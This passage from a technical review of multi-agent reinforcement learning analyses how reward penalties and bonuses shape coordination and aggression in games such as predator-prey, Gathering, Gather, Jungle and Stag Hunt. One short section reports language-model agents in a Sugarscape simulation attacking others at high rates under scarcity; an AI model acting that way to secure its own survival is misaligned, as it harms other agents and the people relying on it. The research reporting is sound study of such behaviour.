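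Poor observation can cause errors even when the penalty is below the threshold. In *PAC*, Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) built a similar game that pays 4 for the right combination and −2 for a near miss, which is below the threshold for three random actions. The game switches at random between two states with different winning combinations, and one of the agents cannot tell the states apart. QMIX settled on a combination that pays 4 in one state and −2 in the other, and estimated its value at 1.1 and 1.4, near the average of 1. PAC gives each agent's value function extra information about the best joint action, and its estimates were correct in both states. An agent that must act only on its own observation still cannot know which state it is in.

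### The predator-prey test

Böhmer and colleagues designed a test that later papers adapted. Eight hunters chase eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Each hunter sees a 5-by-5 window and can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch a neighbouring prey. The prey move at random. If two hunters next to a prey both try to catch it, the team earns 10, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. If only one hunter tries, the team receives a penalty, the size of which the researchers varied. The episode ends when no hunters are left or after 200 steps. Each capture removes two hunters, so the team can make at most four captures and earn at most 40.

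The learners began by choosing all their actions at random and reduced the share of random actions to 5 per cent over the first 50,000 steps. The researchers ran each method about eight times and tested the policies without random actions.

With no penalty, VDN did as well as the paper's own method. It became less reliable as the penalty grew, and failed completely from a penalty of 1.5. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all had a return of 0. The game has no step cost, so a team that never tries to catch anything also gets 0. Successful hunting would have earned up to 40 under the same team reward, so the reward still favoured hunting, but the agents failed to learn it.

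Under the two-hunter condition, failure should begin only at a higher penalty, about 3.3 when $q$ is one fifth and the reward is 10. One likely reason for the gap is that a hunter in this game can also attack when no other hunter is near, which always fails. A network that has not yet learned to distinguish attacks with a partner nearby from attacks without one treats them alike. If a partner is in place only half the time, $q$ falls to one tenth on average and the limit falls to 1.25.

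Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the hunters can all crowd into a corner of the grid and stop exploring other strategies when this failure occurs. They call this a typical outcome that "could arise" but do not report how often it did. In their version of the test, a capture requires two hunters on squares next to the prey, so hunters can be sure of avoiding the penalty by keeping away from it, which could explain why they would gather in a corner.

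Their version also deducted 0.1 from the reward at each step, or up to 20 per episode, so hunters lost reward even when they did nothing. The learners used PPO instead of Q-learning. Hunters that acted on their own observations still learned something when failed attacks were penalized, but they learned slowly and ended with a poorer policy than the researchers' method produced. A policy that received all the hunters' observations combined did worse, with positive returns only when failed attacks carried no penalty. The per-step deduction may have kept the hunters that used their own observations hunting, but the two versions differ in too many ways to tell.

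### The penalty at which VDN fails

Zhang and colleagues ran a two-hunter version of the test with penalties of 2 and 4. QMIX's return was 0 at both penalties. VDN failed at a penalty of 4 but learned to hunt at 2, which contradicts the earlier result that its return was 0 at 2.

In a harder version of the task by Gupta and colleagues, eight hunters chase three prey, and at least three hunters must attack the same prey at once to capture it. The team receives a reward of 1 for a capture and a small penalty when only one or two hunters attempt one. Without the penalty, both VDN and QMIX solved the task.

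| Test | Hunters needed | Steps until random actions fell to 5% | VDN learned at a penalty of | VDN failed at a penalty of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhmer and colleagues | 2 | 50,000 | 0 | 15% of the reward and above |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 200,000 | 20% of the reward | 40% of the reward |
| Gupta and colleagues | 3 | 250,000 or 500,000 | 0.4% of the reward | 0.8% of the reward and above |

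Differences in the length of exploration probably explain much of the disagreement over a penalty of 2. After 50,000 steps, the hunters in the original test took random actions 5 per cent of the time, while those of Zhang and colleagues still did so about 76 per cent of the time. When a hunter's partner acts randomly, attacking is better on average only if the penalty is below about 3.3. A hunter can therefore learn that attacking is better at a penalty of 2 if its partner stays random for long enough, but at 4, longer exploration gives it more evidence against attacking. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but neither team tested it by changing only the exploration period.

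How the papers summarise their runs matters less. Zhang and colleagues report the median of five runs, which looks successful if three of them succeed. Böhmer and colleagues report the mean, and even one successful run among eight would have lifted it above 0. The rules also differ slightly, in that the prey escapes after a failed attempt in the later version.

The much lower limit for three hunters has a simple cause. Both partners now have to attack at the right moment, which happens with probability $q^2$. The same derivation as before gives

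$$r < p\,\frac{1-2q}{q^2}$$

When $q$ is one fifth, attacking looks worse once the penalty exceeds one fifteenth of the reward (6.7 per cent), instead of a third. VDN failed with a penalty about a tenth of that lower threshold. Gupta and colleagues warn that such thresholds do not carry over to their experiments, where hunters can attack alone, a failed attempt does not end the episode and later rewards affect the estimates. The formula is more useful for predicting which way a change will push the learners than for setting a safe penalty.

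### Changing the learner

A richer value function can represent two attacks as worth more than one. Böhmer and colleagues' deep coordination graph keeps VDN's term for each agent and adds a term for each pair of agents, based on both their actions. The pair's term can be high when both attack and low when only one does. For eight hunters with six actions each, the 28 pairs need 36 entries each, or about 1,000 in all for every situation, while a full table of joint actions would need about 1.7 million. One network produces the terms for all the pairs, so each pair learns from the others' experience.

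At a penalty of 2, every run with all 28 pairs learned a nearly optimal policy. When the researchers kept only the pairs that connected the hunters in a line, a ring or a star, some runs did as well and others earned a return of 0. The researchers suggest that the same loop as before explains the failed runs. The lucky early catches may all have come from hunters without a shared term. The hunters would then have stopped trying, and the existing terms would never have been trained on a joint reward.

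To find the best joint action with this method, the hunters have to exchange messages about their pair terms at every step, so it suits teams with a central controller or a reliable link between members. QTRAN, another method that learns a value for whole joint actions, lets the agents act separately after training. It also learned the task at a penalty of 2, but more slowly.

Hunters may fail to learn the value of a joint attack even when their learning method can represent it. QTRAN, QPLEX and WQMIX were all meant to overcome the limits of QMIX, but in the three-hunter test they all failed when the penalty was 0.8 per cent of the reward or more. Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to insufficient exploration, because the methods can value the good joint action correctly only if the hunters try it often enough.

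Zhang and colleagues address this with optimistic exploration, which gives each agent a second network to estimate the best return each action can bring if its partners cooperate. This estimate rises when a result is better than expected and hardly changes when it is worse. A few joint catches are therefore enough to give attacking a high optimistic value, however many lone attempts have failed. When agents explore, they favour actions with high optimistic values instead of choosing evenly among all actions. Partners then attack more often, which raises $q$ and corrects the ordinary VDN or QMIX estimates. At test time, the agents use only these ordinary estimates.

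With this change, both VDN and QMIX learned to hunt at penalties of 2 and 4, and did so faster than QTRAN and WQMIX. Increasing exploration in other ways did not help. At a penalty of 4, the QMIX hunters ended up doing nothing each time, whether the added exploration came from ordinary random actions, noise in QMIX's estimates or a bonus for surprising outcomes.

Optimistic estimates are less reliable in games with a lot of chance, because good teamwork and good luck are hard to tell apart in an estimate that follows the best results. If a lone attack occasionally succeeded by chance, its optimistic value would also be high, and the hunters would keep trying it. The separate ordinary estimates limit this problem, because the luck affects only which actions the agents explore.

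Gupta and colleagues' UneVEn also works through exploration, but finds good actions by practising on easier rewards. The agents learn from many reward functions at once, which weight the same events differently. At the start of each episode, the program draws six sets of weights at random around the real ones. The spread was much wider than the penalties tested, so many of the practice rewards must have had no penalty for a failed attempt, or even a small bonus. Hunters can learn to attack together under these easier rewards, and those attacks give them experience they can use to learn the real task. Over the first 250,000 or 500,000 steps, the program gradually shifts to choosing actions by the real reward alone.

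The version that followed whichever reward had the highest estimated return solved the three-hunter task at every penalty tested, up to 1.6 per cent of the reward. A version that picked one practice reward at random for each episode was less consistent at the highest penalties, because some of the rewards it picked were harder than the real one. Agents that explored using only the real reward failed to learn at the higher penalties. The method requires a reward function that can be split into known events and weights, which is easy if the designer wrote it as a list of terms.

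Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why several of the richer methods still get stuck on poor joint actions. In these methods, the joint action with the highest estimated value influences how the learner weights its data. The learner then fits new values, which may change which action ranks highest. If the same action still ranks highest after each fit, it is a stable point, and learning stops there even when a better action exists. QPLEX can have several stable points at poor actions. In WQMIX, the best action is sometimes not a stable point, so the learner can find it and then lose it.

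Their remedy, MRVF, fits the values in several rounds. In each round, a joint action's value is how much it improves on the action chosen in the previous round, or 0 if it is worse. Suppose the hunters first settle on doing nothing, which gives a reward of 0. In the next round, a lone attack counts as 0 instead of $-p$, while a joint attack keeps its full value of $r$, so the penalty no longer hides the reward. Tao and colleagues report that MRVF did better than existing methods on predator-prey and other tasks.

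### Changing the reward

All of these methods leave the game's reward unchanged. A designer can instead lower or remove the penalty, which takes no extra work to implement and works with any learner. Without a penalty, a hunter next to its prey never does worse by attacking than by holding back. VDN solved both the two-hunter and three-hunter tests without the penalty. Hunters can learn to attack together without it because lone attacks already fail when a capture requires two or three attackers.

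The penalty does matter if a failed attack causes real harm, such as an injured hunter or a damaged robot. With a smaller penalty, the hunters learn less caution than the designer wants. Gupta and colleagues trained several methods on the three-hunter task at a penalty of 0.004 and tested the finished policies at 0.2 and 0.5. The VDN hunters had learned to catch prey at the low penalty, but did badly at the high ones because they had not learned to avoid failed attempts. The UneVEn hunters coped because they had learned what each event was worth separately and could apply the new penalty without further training.

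The same trade-off appears in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of StarCraft II battles used to compare methods. According to Gupta and colleagues, its designers left out any penalty for losing one's own units so that QMIX could learn the battles. When Gupta and colleagues added a penalty that weighted the team's losses as heavily as the enemy's, VDN and QMIX failed on many maps, including one rated easy. Both still succeeded with half that weight. A commander who cares about losses would want the heavier penalty, since a policy trained without any penalty gets no direct reward for sparing its own units.

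A designer can also start without a penalty and raise it during training. The two-hunter condition suggests waiting until each hunter attacks in more than half of the steps in which both are in position. From then on, attacking together looks no worse than holding back, however large the team penalty is. The designer can then raise the penalty to its intended level, though the hunters still have to learn not to attack when they are alone. If each hunter is penalised only for its own failed attempts, half is not enough. With a penalty twice the reward, the partner would have to attack more than two thirds of the time. UneVEn is similar, but it trains on easy and hard rewards side by side. Raising the penalty over time changes the reward for part of the training, so the designer should judge the final policy by its return under the full penalty.

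## Attacks between foragers competing for food

In most foraging games, agents receive no reward for hitting each other, and in some they are penalized for it. Foragers often learn to attack anyway, because removing a rival from the game leaves more food for the others. Whether an attack increases the attacker's total reward depends on how much of that food the attacker collects and on what it loses by attacking, including time.

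### Tagging in the Gathering game

Leibo and colleagues studied such attacks with two agents in a game called Gathering, which is different from MAgent2's Gather. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Neither agent gets a reward or a penalty for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone.

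The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out, and trained independent Q-learners for 40 million steps. They measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the number of steps in which both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

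A simple model shows why both settings matter. Suppose the field produces $\lambda$ apples per step, and one agent can collect at most $m$ per step. If apples are scarce ($\lambda \le m$), two equally good agents get $\lambda/2$ each per step, and an agent on its own gets all of $\lambda$. Tagging the rival takes $k$ steps of aiming and firing, in which the attacker gives up at most $k\lambda/2$ apples. The rival then stays away for $N$ steps, which brings the attacker an extra $N\lambda/2$. The attacker therefore ends up with more apples if $N > k$. If $k$ is ten, tagging is worthwhile when it removes the rival for 50 steps, but not for five.

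If the field produces at least as much as both agents can collect ($\lambda \ge 2m$), each already harvests as fast as it can, so removing the rival gains nothing and aiming wastes time. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why their agents rarely attacked each other at very high abundance. An agent also loses time aiming before it gains anything from tagging, which is probably why agents that discounted the future more steeply fired less. Agents with smaller neural networks also fired less.

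To classify the dilemma, the researchers drew up a payoff table for each combination of settings. They trained the peaceful policies with plentiful apples and short removals, and the aggressive ones with scarce apples and long removals. Some combinations produced no social dilemma, but most of the rest produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear. Greed is the gain from removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. Fear arises because a peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one never has the apples to itself, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with them.

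In those settings, fighting is a bad optimum, at least between these two kinds of policy, because an agent earns more by being aggressive whatever its rival does. More training is unlikely to reduce the fighting. Agents that are still poor at the game are more peaceful because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

### Eating or killing in Gather

With the default rewards of MAgent2's Gather, a food item, which takes five attacks to eat, is worth

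$$5 + 5 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 7$$

before step costs, which add up to only 0.05 over five steps. Killing a neighbour takes one attack and costs 0.1. The kill therefore pays if it raises the amount of food that the killer can expect to eat by more than 0.1/7, or about 1.4 per cent of one item.

This threshold is very low. Suppose the victim would have eaten one more item, and each of the remaining agents nearby is now equally likely to get it. The killer gains on average as long as fewer than 70 agents, including itself, are competing for that item. On Gather's large map, far fewer than 70 are likely to compete for any one item.

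The penalty is not the whole cost. As the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* page explains, an agent can either move or attack in a step, so a kill also uses up a turn. How much the turn is worth depends on the food around the agent:

- An agent with enough food in reach to keep it eating until the episode ends earns 7/5 = 1.4 per step. A kill then costs 1.5 in all, or 21 per cent of an item.
- If the food will run out before the episode does, the lost turn only delays the remaining meals. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one item left to eat, the delay costs about 0.07, and the threshold is about 2.4 per cent.
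- An agent with no food to reach loses nothing by spending a turn on a kill, so the threshold stays at 1.4 per cent.

An agent may also have reason to kill a neighbour before the neighbour kills it. An agent that could still have eaten one item loses 8 by dying, which is the death penalty of 1 plus the 7 it would have received for the item. Killing the neighbour carries a penalty of 0.1, so it raises the agent's expected reward if the neighbour would otherwise have killed the agent with a probability above 1.25 per cent, even if the kill brings no extra food. The motive is also self-reinforcing, because every agent that learns to strike first makes its neighbours more dangerous to one another.

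A kill creates no food and adds 1.1 in penalties, 0.1 for the attacker and 1 for the victim. Giving every agent the sum of all agents' rewards would still not reliably prevent kills. If dead agents stop receiving the step penalty of 0.01, a death with more than 110 steps left avoids more than 1.1 in step penalties. A group that maximises its total reward would then do better with fewer members once there is little food left to gather.

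Two descriptions of the game differ on when agents start fighting. Zheng and colleagues trained agents on the original MAgent version and saw them rush to the food at first, then try to kill each other whenever two came close. They give no figures or reward values for this observation. The Farama Foundation reports no observations but expects agents to leave each other alone until food is scarce, when they may attack to monopolise it.

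The two accounts fit together better if scarcity is local. Agents that rush to the same cluster of food soon have little left to share, however much remains elsewhere on the map. They are also within striking range of each other, which gives each a further motive to strike first. By the arithmetic above, an agent has a reason to keep eating while plenty of food is in reach, but because food can run short locally, fighting should break out long before the whole map is bare.

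### What a higher attack penalty does

A designer who sees too much killing may think of raising the attack penalty. This works badly against fighting, because an agent pays the penalty five times for a meal and only once for a kill. With an attack penalty of $a$, a food item is worth $7.5 - 5a$, and a kill pays if it brings more than

$$\frac{a}{7.5 - 5a}$$

of an item. The last column of the table gives an alternative: an extra charge for hitting agents only, with the general attack penalty left at 0.1. It sets the same threshold and leaves a meal worth 7.

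| Attack penalty | Value of a food item | A kill pays above this share of an item | Charge for hitting agents only, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 7 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 2.7 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 100% | 6.9 |

At a penalty of 1.5, eating a food item earns no net reward. The shaping reward stops guiding agents towards a meal at a much lower penalty, above about 0.5, because each of the first four strikes at a food item then loses more than the 0.5 it earns. An agent that has never finished a meal would learn not to attack food, much as the hunters in the previous section learned to leave their prey alone.

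A penalty for hitting agents avoids this problem. It should also give agents less reason to strike first, since neighbours that face the same penalty have less reason to attack. Gather has no setting for it, but according to the Farama Foundation, the designer of a new MAgent2 game can specify a reward for killing each type of agent. Because one hit kills in Gather, a negative kill reward would have the same effect. However, the penalty has to match what an agent expects to gain from a rival's death. Even a penalty of 6.9 does not deter an agent that can expect two extra items.

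### Crowding in Survivor

*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of agents in Survivor, a game built on MAgent. Survivor has the same rewards as Gather for eating, dying and each time step. The map has 160 food items in its centre, and an episode lasts 200 steps. All agents used a single policy, trained to raise the population's total reward. The table shows averages over 100 games after training.

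| Agents | Food items per agent | Survivors | Share that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 0.70 | 227 | 1% |
| 630 | 0.25 | 490 | 22% |

Both populations ate all the food. In the smaller one (225 agents, according to the paper's text), agents gathered food and hardly ever killed each other. In the larger one, agents close to the food rushed in to eat, while those farther away, near the walls, formed groups and attacked others.

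Food was already short in the smaller population, with less than one item per agent, so a shortage alone did not start the fighting. If the map stayed the same size, agents in the larger population also had more rivals within reach, and more of them had no food in sight. The attacks came from the agents with no food in sight, which fits the arithmetic for Gather, where an agent without food in reach loses nothing by using its turn to attack.

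There may be a simpler explanation, because the paper is inconsistent about the reward for killing. Its description of the game mentions a reward for killing, smaller than the one for eating, but two sentences later mentions a small negative reward instead. The results section mentions only the negative reward. The appendix lists a penalty of 0.1 for attacking another agent, but a reward of 1 for attacking as part of a group.

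If the appendix is right, agents far from the food attacked in groups because they were rewarded for it. Under these rewards, two attackers that receive 1 each gain more than their victim loses by dying, so such attacks raise the population's total reward. The average rewards that Khan and colleagues report, 946 for the smaller population and 674 for the larger, do not settle whether the appendix is right. The entire smaller population could earn at most 160 × 5 = 800 from food, so 946 cannot be an average per agent under the listed rewards. Survivor is therefore weak evidence that scarcity alone produces attacks.

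### Jungle, where attacking pays more than eating

The game Jungle explicitly rewards agents for attacking each other. Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018) designed it for *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* as a "moral dilemma" for 20 agents on a 30-by-30 grid with 12 stationary food items. In each step, an agent can move to or attack one of the four squares next to it. It receives 1 for attacking food and 2 for attacking another agent, which loses 4. Attacking an empty square incurs a penalty of 0.01.

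Suppose two agents stand side by side, each next to a food item. For a single step, the rewards give this payoff table, with the row player's payoff first:

| Own choice | Neighbour eats | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
| Attack | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A forager gets 1 more reward for attacking than for eating, whatever its neighbour does. But if both attack, they lose 2 each, while if both eat, they gain 1 each. The designers wrote this Prisoner's Dilemma directly into the rewards, whereas in Gathering the dilemma arose from competition for apples.

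Agents face this choice only some of the time. If a food item fills one square, two agents eating from it stand diagonally to each other or on opposite sides of the food, so neither can reach the other. To hit an eater, an agent has to stand on one of the eater's other sides, which usually means leaving the food.

Jiang and colleagues tested several learning methods in games of 120 steps. Independent Q-learners earned 0.24 per step on average and made 7.35 attacks on one another. Agents trained with DGN, the researchers' own method, earned 0.66 and made 1.14 attacks. Both kinds of agent learn from their own reward, but a DGN agent also receives information from its three nearest neighbours before it acts.

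The attacks explain only a small part of the gap in reward. Each one lowers the combined reward of attacker and victim by 2. Even if the figures are attacks per agent per game, about 6.2 extra attacks lower the average reward by 6.2 × 2/120, or 0.10 per step, while the gap is 0.42. Most of the rest must be food that the Q-learners did not eat. Jiang and colleagues saw them hesitate as well as fight, so the threat of an attack probably reduced reward more than the attacks did.

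*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) later compared nine methods on the same game and estimated that no method could earn more than about 0.95 per step. With three of the methods, most agents stayed away from the food, where others could have attacked them, and earned about 0. QMIX, which learns from the whole team's reward, earned 0.04. Its agents learned not to attack, but most of the time they did not eat either.

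QMIX failed to learn peaceful eating, even though it would have earned far more under the same team reward. Yi and colleagues suggest that the value of a joint action may be too hard to learn with 20 agents. Their method did best, at 0.86. It lets each agent learn how much of its reward to pass on to its neighbours, so the neighbours gain when it does well.

The peaceful behavior of DGN agents is harder to classify because they learn from individual rewards. Neither paper reports whether a single agent would get more reward if it switched to attacking. If so, the agents have merely failed to discover a form of attack that would increase their reward.

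### Tagging that protects a shared resource

In Gather, fighting can change who eats the food but cannot create more of it. In Gathering, apples grow back at the same rate no matter how fast the agents pick them, but in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, overharvesting destroys the supply. An apple there grows back with a probability of 1 per cent per step if one or two others remain within two squares, 5 per cent if three or four do, and 10 per cent if more do. As in Gathering, tagging earns no reward in itself.

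Training went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, agents gained nothing from tagging and learned not to do it. They then became so efficient that they stripped the field of apples. From about episode 1,500, they discovered that tagging a rival in a nearly bare field left more apples for themselves, and they gradually began tagging each other even when apples were less scarce. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels.

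Efficiency recovered because fewer agents were harvesting. With time-outs of 25 steps, one tag about every four steps keeps half of the twelve agents out of the game on average. When the researchers disabled tagging, agents often emptied the field before the end of the episode. Even so, efficiency recovered only to about the level of agents that had barely learned to harvest.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to hold a small territory and drive the others out, and it collected more apples than they did. It harvested this territory sustainably. An agent with sole access has a reason to leave some apples unpicked, because it will get the ones that grow back. The other eleven could not count on getting the regrown apples, and they depleted most of the rest of the map.

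Exclusion also made the outcome less equal. In these experiments, all twelve agents could tag, and walls divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but the others never caught up if one region was richer. With more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

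Perolat and colleagues also estimated how an agent's return depends on how many others tag. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers however many of the others tagged, so the equilibrium is for everyone to tag. The average return over all agents was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, so each agent's incentive to tag led to more tagging than was best for the group.

A designer who removes the beam or heavily penalizes its use may therefore get peaceful agents that strip the field of food. The beams in the later games Cleanup and Harvest work differently. They reduce the reward of the agent they hit instead of removing it from play, so it can go on harvesting.

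### Language models under scarcity

Agents built on language models can also attack one another over food, but for different reasons. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed such agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. The agents died when they ran out of energy. They could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack. When resources were plentiful, they shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates rose above 80 per cent with the strongest models tested.

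These agents chose their actions from a text description of their situation and were not trained on a reward in the simulation. Their behaviour came from the models' earlier training and the wording of the prompt. As in Gathering, they attacked more when food was short. But there was no penalty for dying or attacking, so the result cannot show how such penalties affect agents that learn by trial and error.

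## Bonuses for capturing and gathering together

When food is scarce, an agent can gain by removing its rivals. A group bonus instead makes agents useful to one another by rewarding them for catching or collecting something together. An agent receives the bonus only if a partner joins in, so the effect depends on the size of the bonus and how likely a partner is to join.

### How a bonus changes the choice

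In the Stag Hunt described earlier, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner also hunts it more than half the time. If the designer raises the payoff for catching the stag together from 4 to 6, hunting the stag earns $6p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the partner hunts it too, while hunting the hare still earns $3p + (1-p)$. Hunting the stag is then the better choice whenever $p$ is above one quarter.

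Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, work with the same comparison for any Stag Hunt. With payoffs of $R$ for joint hunting, $S$ for hunting alone, $T$ for leaving a partner to hunt alone and $P$ for both playing safe, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}$$

A bonus raises only $R$, so each additional point lowers the break-even value by less than the one before. In the example, joint payoffs of 4, 5, 6 and 12 give break-even values of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/10.

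The break-even also indicates where learning will lead. Suppose each agent hunts whenever it expects its partner to hunt with a probability above $p^*$, and adjusts that expectation to what it sees. Two agents that both start above $p^*$ see each other hunt and carry on. Two that both start below it end up playing safe. A lower $p^*$ therefore enlarges the set of starting points from which the agents learn to hunt together. When $p^*$ is below one half, game theorists call joint hunting risk-dominant. (A footnote in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

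A small bonus for mutual cooperation does not change the best choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the example given earlier, exploiting a cooperator yields 1 more reward than cooperating with it, so the bonus $B$ must exceed 1 before cooperating can be the better reply. Above that, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, and cooperating breaks even when the partner cooperates with probability $1/B$, which is half the time for a bonus of 2 and a quarter of the time for a bonus of 4.

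Designers can also reward an agent that hunts the stag alone. In the Stag Hunt above, raising this agent's payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers the break-even to one third, the same effect as adding 1 to the joint payoff. If the lone hunter's payoff is above 1, hunting the stag is better whatever the partner does. The drawback is that agents earn reward for failed hunts.

### When the best outcome is not the learned one

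When two agents both hunt hare, neither has a reason to switch to stag alone, however large the joint bonus is. Its payoff would fall from 1 to 0, because the bonus requires both agents to hunt stag. The safe outcome therefore remains an equilibrium, and agents that have settled there may never learn how large the bonus is.

Agents in a grid world rarely meet by accident. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on a 5-by-5 grid with two plants and a stag. A plant was worth 1 point. If both agents stepped onto the stag at the same time, each got 5 points, but an agent that stepped onto it alone lost $g$ points. If both agents' positions were random and independent, an agent stepping onto the stag would find its partner there one time in 25, for an average reward of $5/25 - 24g/25$. This is positive only if $g$ is below about 0.21. With $g = 1$, the joint reward would have to exceed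 24 for stepping onto the stag to be better on average than standing on an empty square.

In the actual game, the stag moved towards the nearest agent instead of being placed at random, and the agent it was chasing often ran into it alone. When the researchers made the stag run away, the agents never learned to hunt it, even though joint hunting was still the best equilibrium. This was because random exploration hardly ever put both agents on the stag at once.

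Even in the simple matrix game, the same rewards can lead different learners to different outcomes. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) tested several algorithms on a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5 for hunting together, 0 for hunting alone, 3 for leaving the partner to hunt alone and 2 for both playing safe. These payoffs again give a break-even of one half. Three of the algorithms reached the stag in all 30 runs, and the others did not do so consistently.

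Attitude to risk also affects whether agents hunt together. In a Stag Hunt with several steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied only how risk-averse the learners were. The least risk-averse pairs hunted together and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse earned about 20. However, the safe policies' returns barely changed when the partner behaved erratically, whereas the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) reports a similar split in a repeated Stag Hunt. A risk-averse variant of PPO ended up hunting hares and a risk-seeking one cooperated, while ordinary PPO kept fluctuating and hunted the stag about 63 per cent of the time. That result is harder to use because the paper labels the same risk setting as risk-seeking in one experiment and risk-averse in another.

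Before training, a designer can check whether the rewards favour joint action when agents act at random. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) modified some of its test games so that the expected first learning step favours cooperation. In its BoulderPush game, two agents receive 0.1 for pushing a boulder together and −0.02 if only one pushes. Once both are in place, a partner that picks at random among four moves pushes a quarter of the time, so pushing brings an average of only 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.01. Its foraging game gives 0.5 for a joint success and −0.015 for a lone attempt, so with a partner that picks at random among five actions, the average is 0.088. Both figures assume that the agents have already reached their places, and a bonus does little to get them there.

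### Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues varied the size of a group bonus in Wolfpack, the second game in their 2017 paper. Two wolves chase a prey and capture it when either one touches it. Every wolf within a set distance of the prey, called the capture radius, then receives a reward. The capturing wolf gets $r_{\text{lone}}$ if it is the only one inside the radius, and each wolf gets $r_{\text{team}}$ if both are inside. In the researchers' story, the rewards differ because a lone wolf may be unable to keep scavengers away from the carcass.

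They trained pairs of independent Q-learners under different ratios of team to lone reward and different capture radii, and measured the average number of wolves per capture. This average lies between 1 and 2, and a higher value means more joint hunting. Increasing either the reward ratio or the capture radius raised it.

The effect of the bonus is easier to interpret than the effect of the radius. If the measure counts every wolf inside the radius, as the reward does, a larger radius raises the measure even when the wolves move as before. A larger radius also makes the team reward easier to find by accident, much as a higher $p$ does in the Stag Hunt.

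The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In some runs they first found each other and then hunted as a pair. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived. The second way only pays if the bonus makes up for the delay. Suppose the partner needs $w$ steps to arrive and the prey is still catchable by then with probability $s$. Ignoring later captures, waiting is better than striking at once if

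$$\frac{r_{\text{team}}}{r_{\text{lone}}} > \frac{1}{s\,\gamma^{w}}$$

With the paper's default discount factor of 0.99, the team reward must be at least 1.22 times the lone reward to justify waiting 20 steps if the prey never escapes, and at least 2.44 times if it escapes half the time.

To see which dilemma the wolves faced, the researchers drew up payoff tables as they had for Gathering, taking cooperative policies from runs with a large bonus and radius and lone-hunting policies from runs with a small bonus and radius. Depending on the settings, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken. Chicken involves greed but no fear, because each agent would like to exploit a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst outcome. The paper's introduction calls Wolfpack a Prisoner's Dilemma, but its results section reports all three types. Lone hunting is a bad optimum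 under some settings, while under others each wolf would do best to join a partner that hunts in a pack, and wolves that still hunt alone have failed to learn.

### Larger networks, patience and experience

The same paper changed the learners but kept the rules of both games. Defecting means firing at the rival in Gathering, where agents compete for apples, and capturing prey alone in Wolfpack.

| Change to the learners | Gathering | Wolfpack |
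|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | more firing | fewer lone captures |
| Less discounting of the future | more firing | more lone captures |
| More stored experience to learn from | less firing | fewer lone captures |

A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aggression is harder to learn than cooperation in Gathering, but cooperation is harder in Wolfpack, because a pack hunter has to act on where its partner is, which a lone hunter can ignore. A payoff table can't be used to predict this effect of network size.

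More stored experience gave agents more practice with the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, this practice helped agents evade beams more than it helped them aim, and in Wolfpack it helped the wolves coordinate.

In Wolfpack, the experiment found more lone captures among the patient wolves, which is puzzling. By the waiting condition above, patience should favour waiting for a partner, because a less patient wolf, with a discount factor of 0.9, would value a team reward 20 steps away at only 12 per cent of its size. The paper explains the effect of discounting only for Gathering.

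### Who receives the reward

Wolfpack rewards every wolf near the prey when it is caught. Other hunting games split the reward among the hunters or give it all to the one that catches the prey. Suppose a capture is worth 1, a lone hunter succeeds with probability $u$, and two hunters that hunt one prey together succeed with probability $v$.

| Payment rule | Average reward for each joint hunter | Joint hunting is better if |
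|---|---|---|
| Every hunter nearby gets the full reward | $v$ | $v > u$ |
| The hunters split the reward equally | $v/2$ | $v > 2u$ |
| Only the captor gets it (each equally likely) | $v/2$ | $v > 2u$ |
| Nobody gets it unless two strike at once | depends on what each striker receives | always, since a lone hunter gets nothing |

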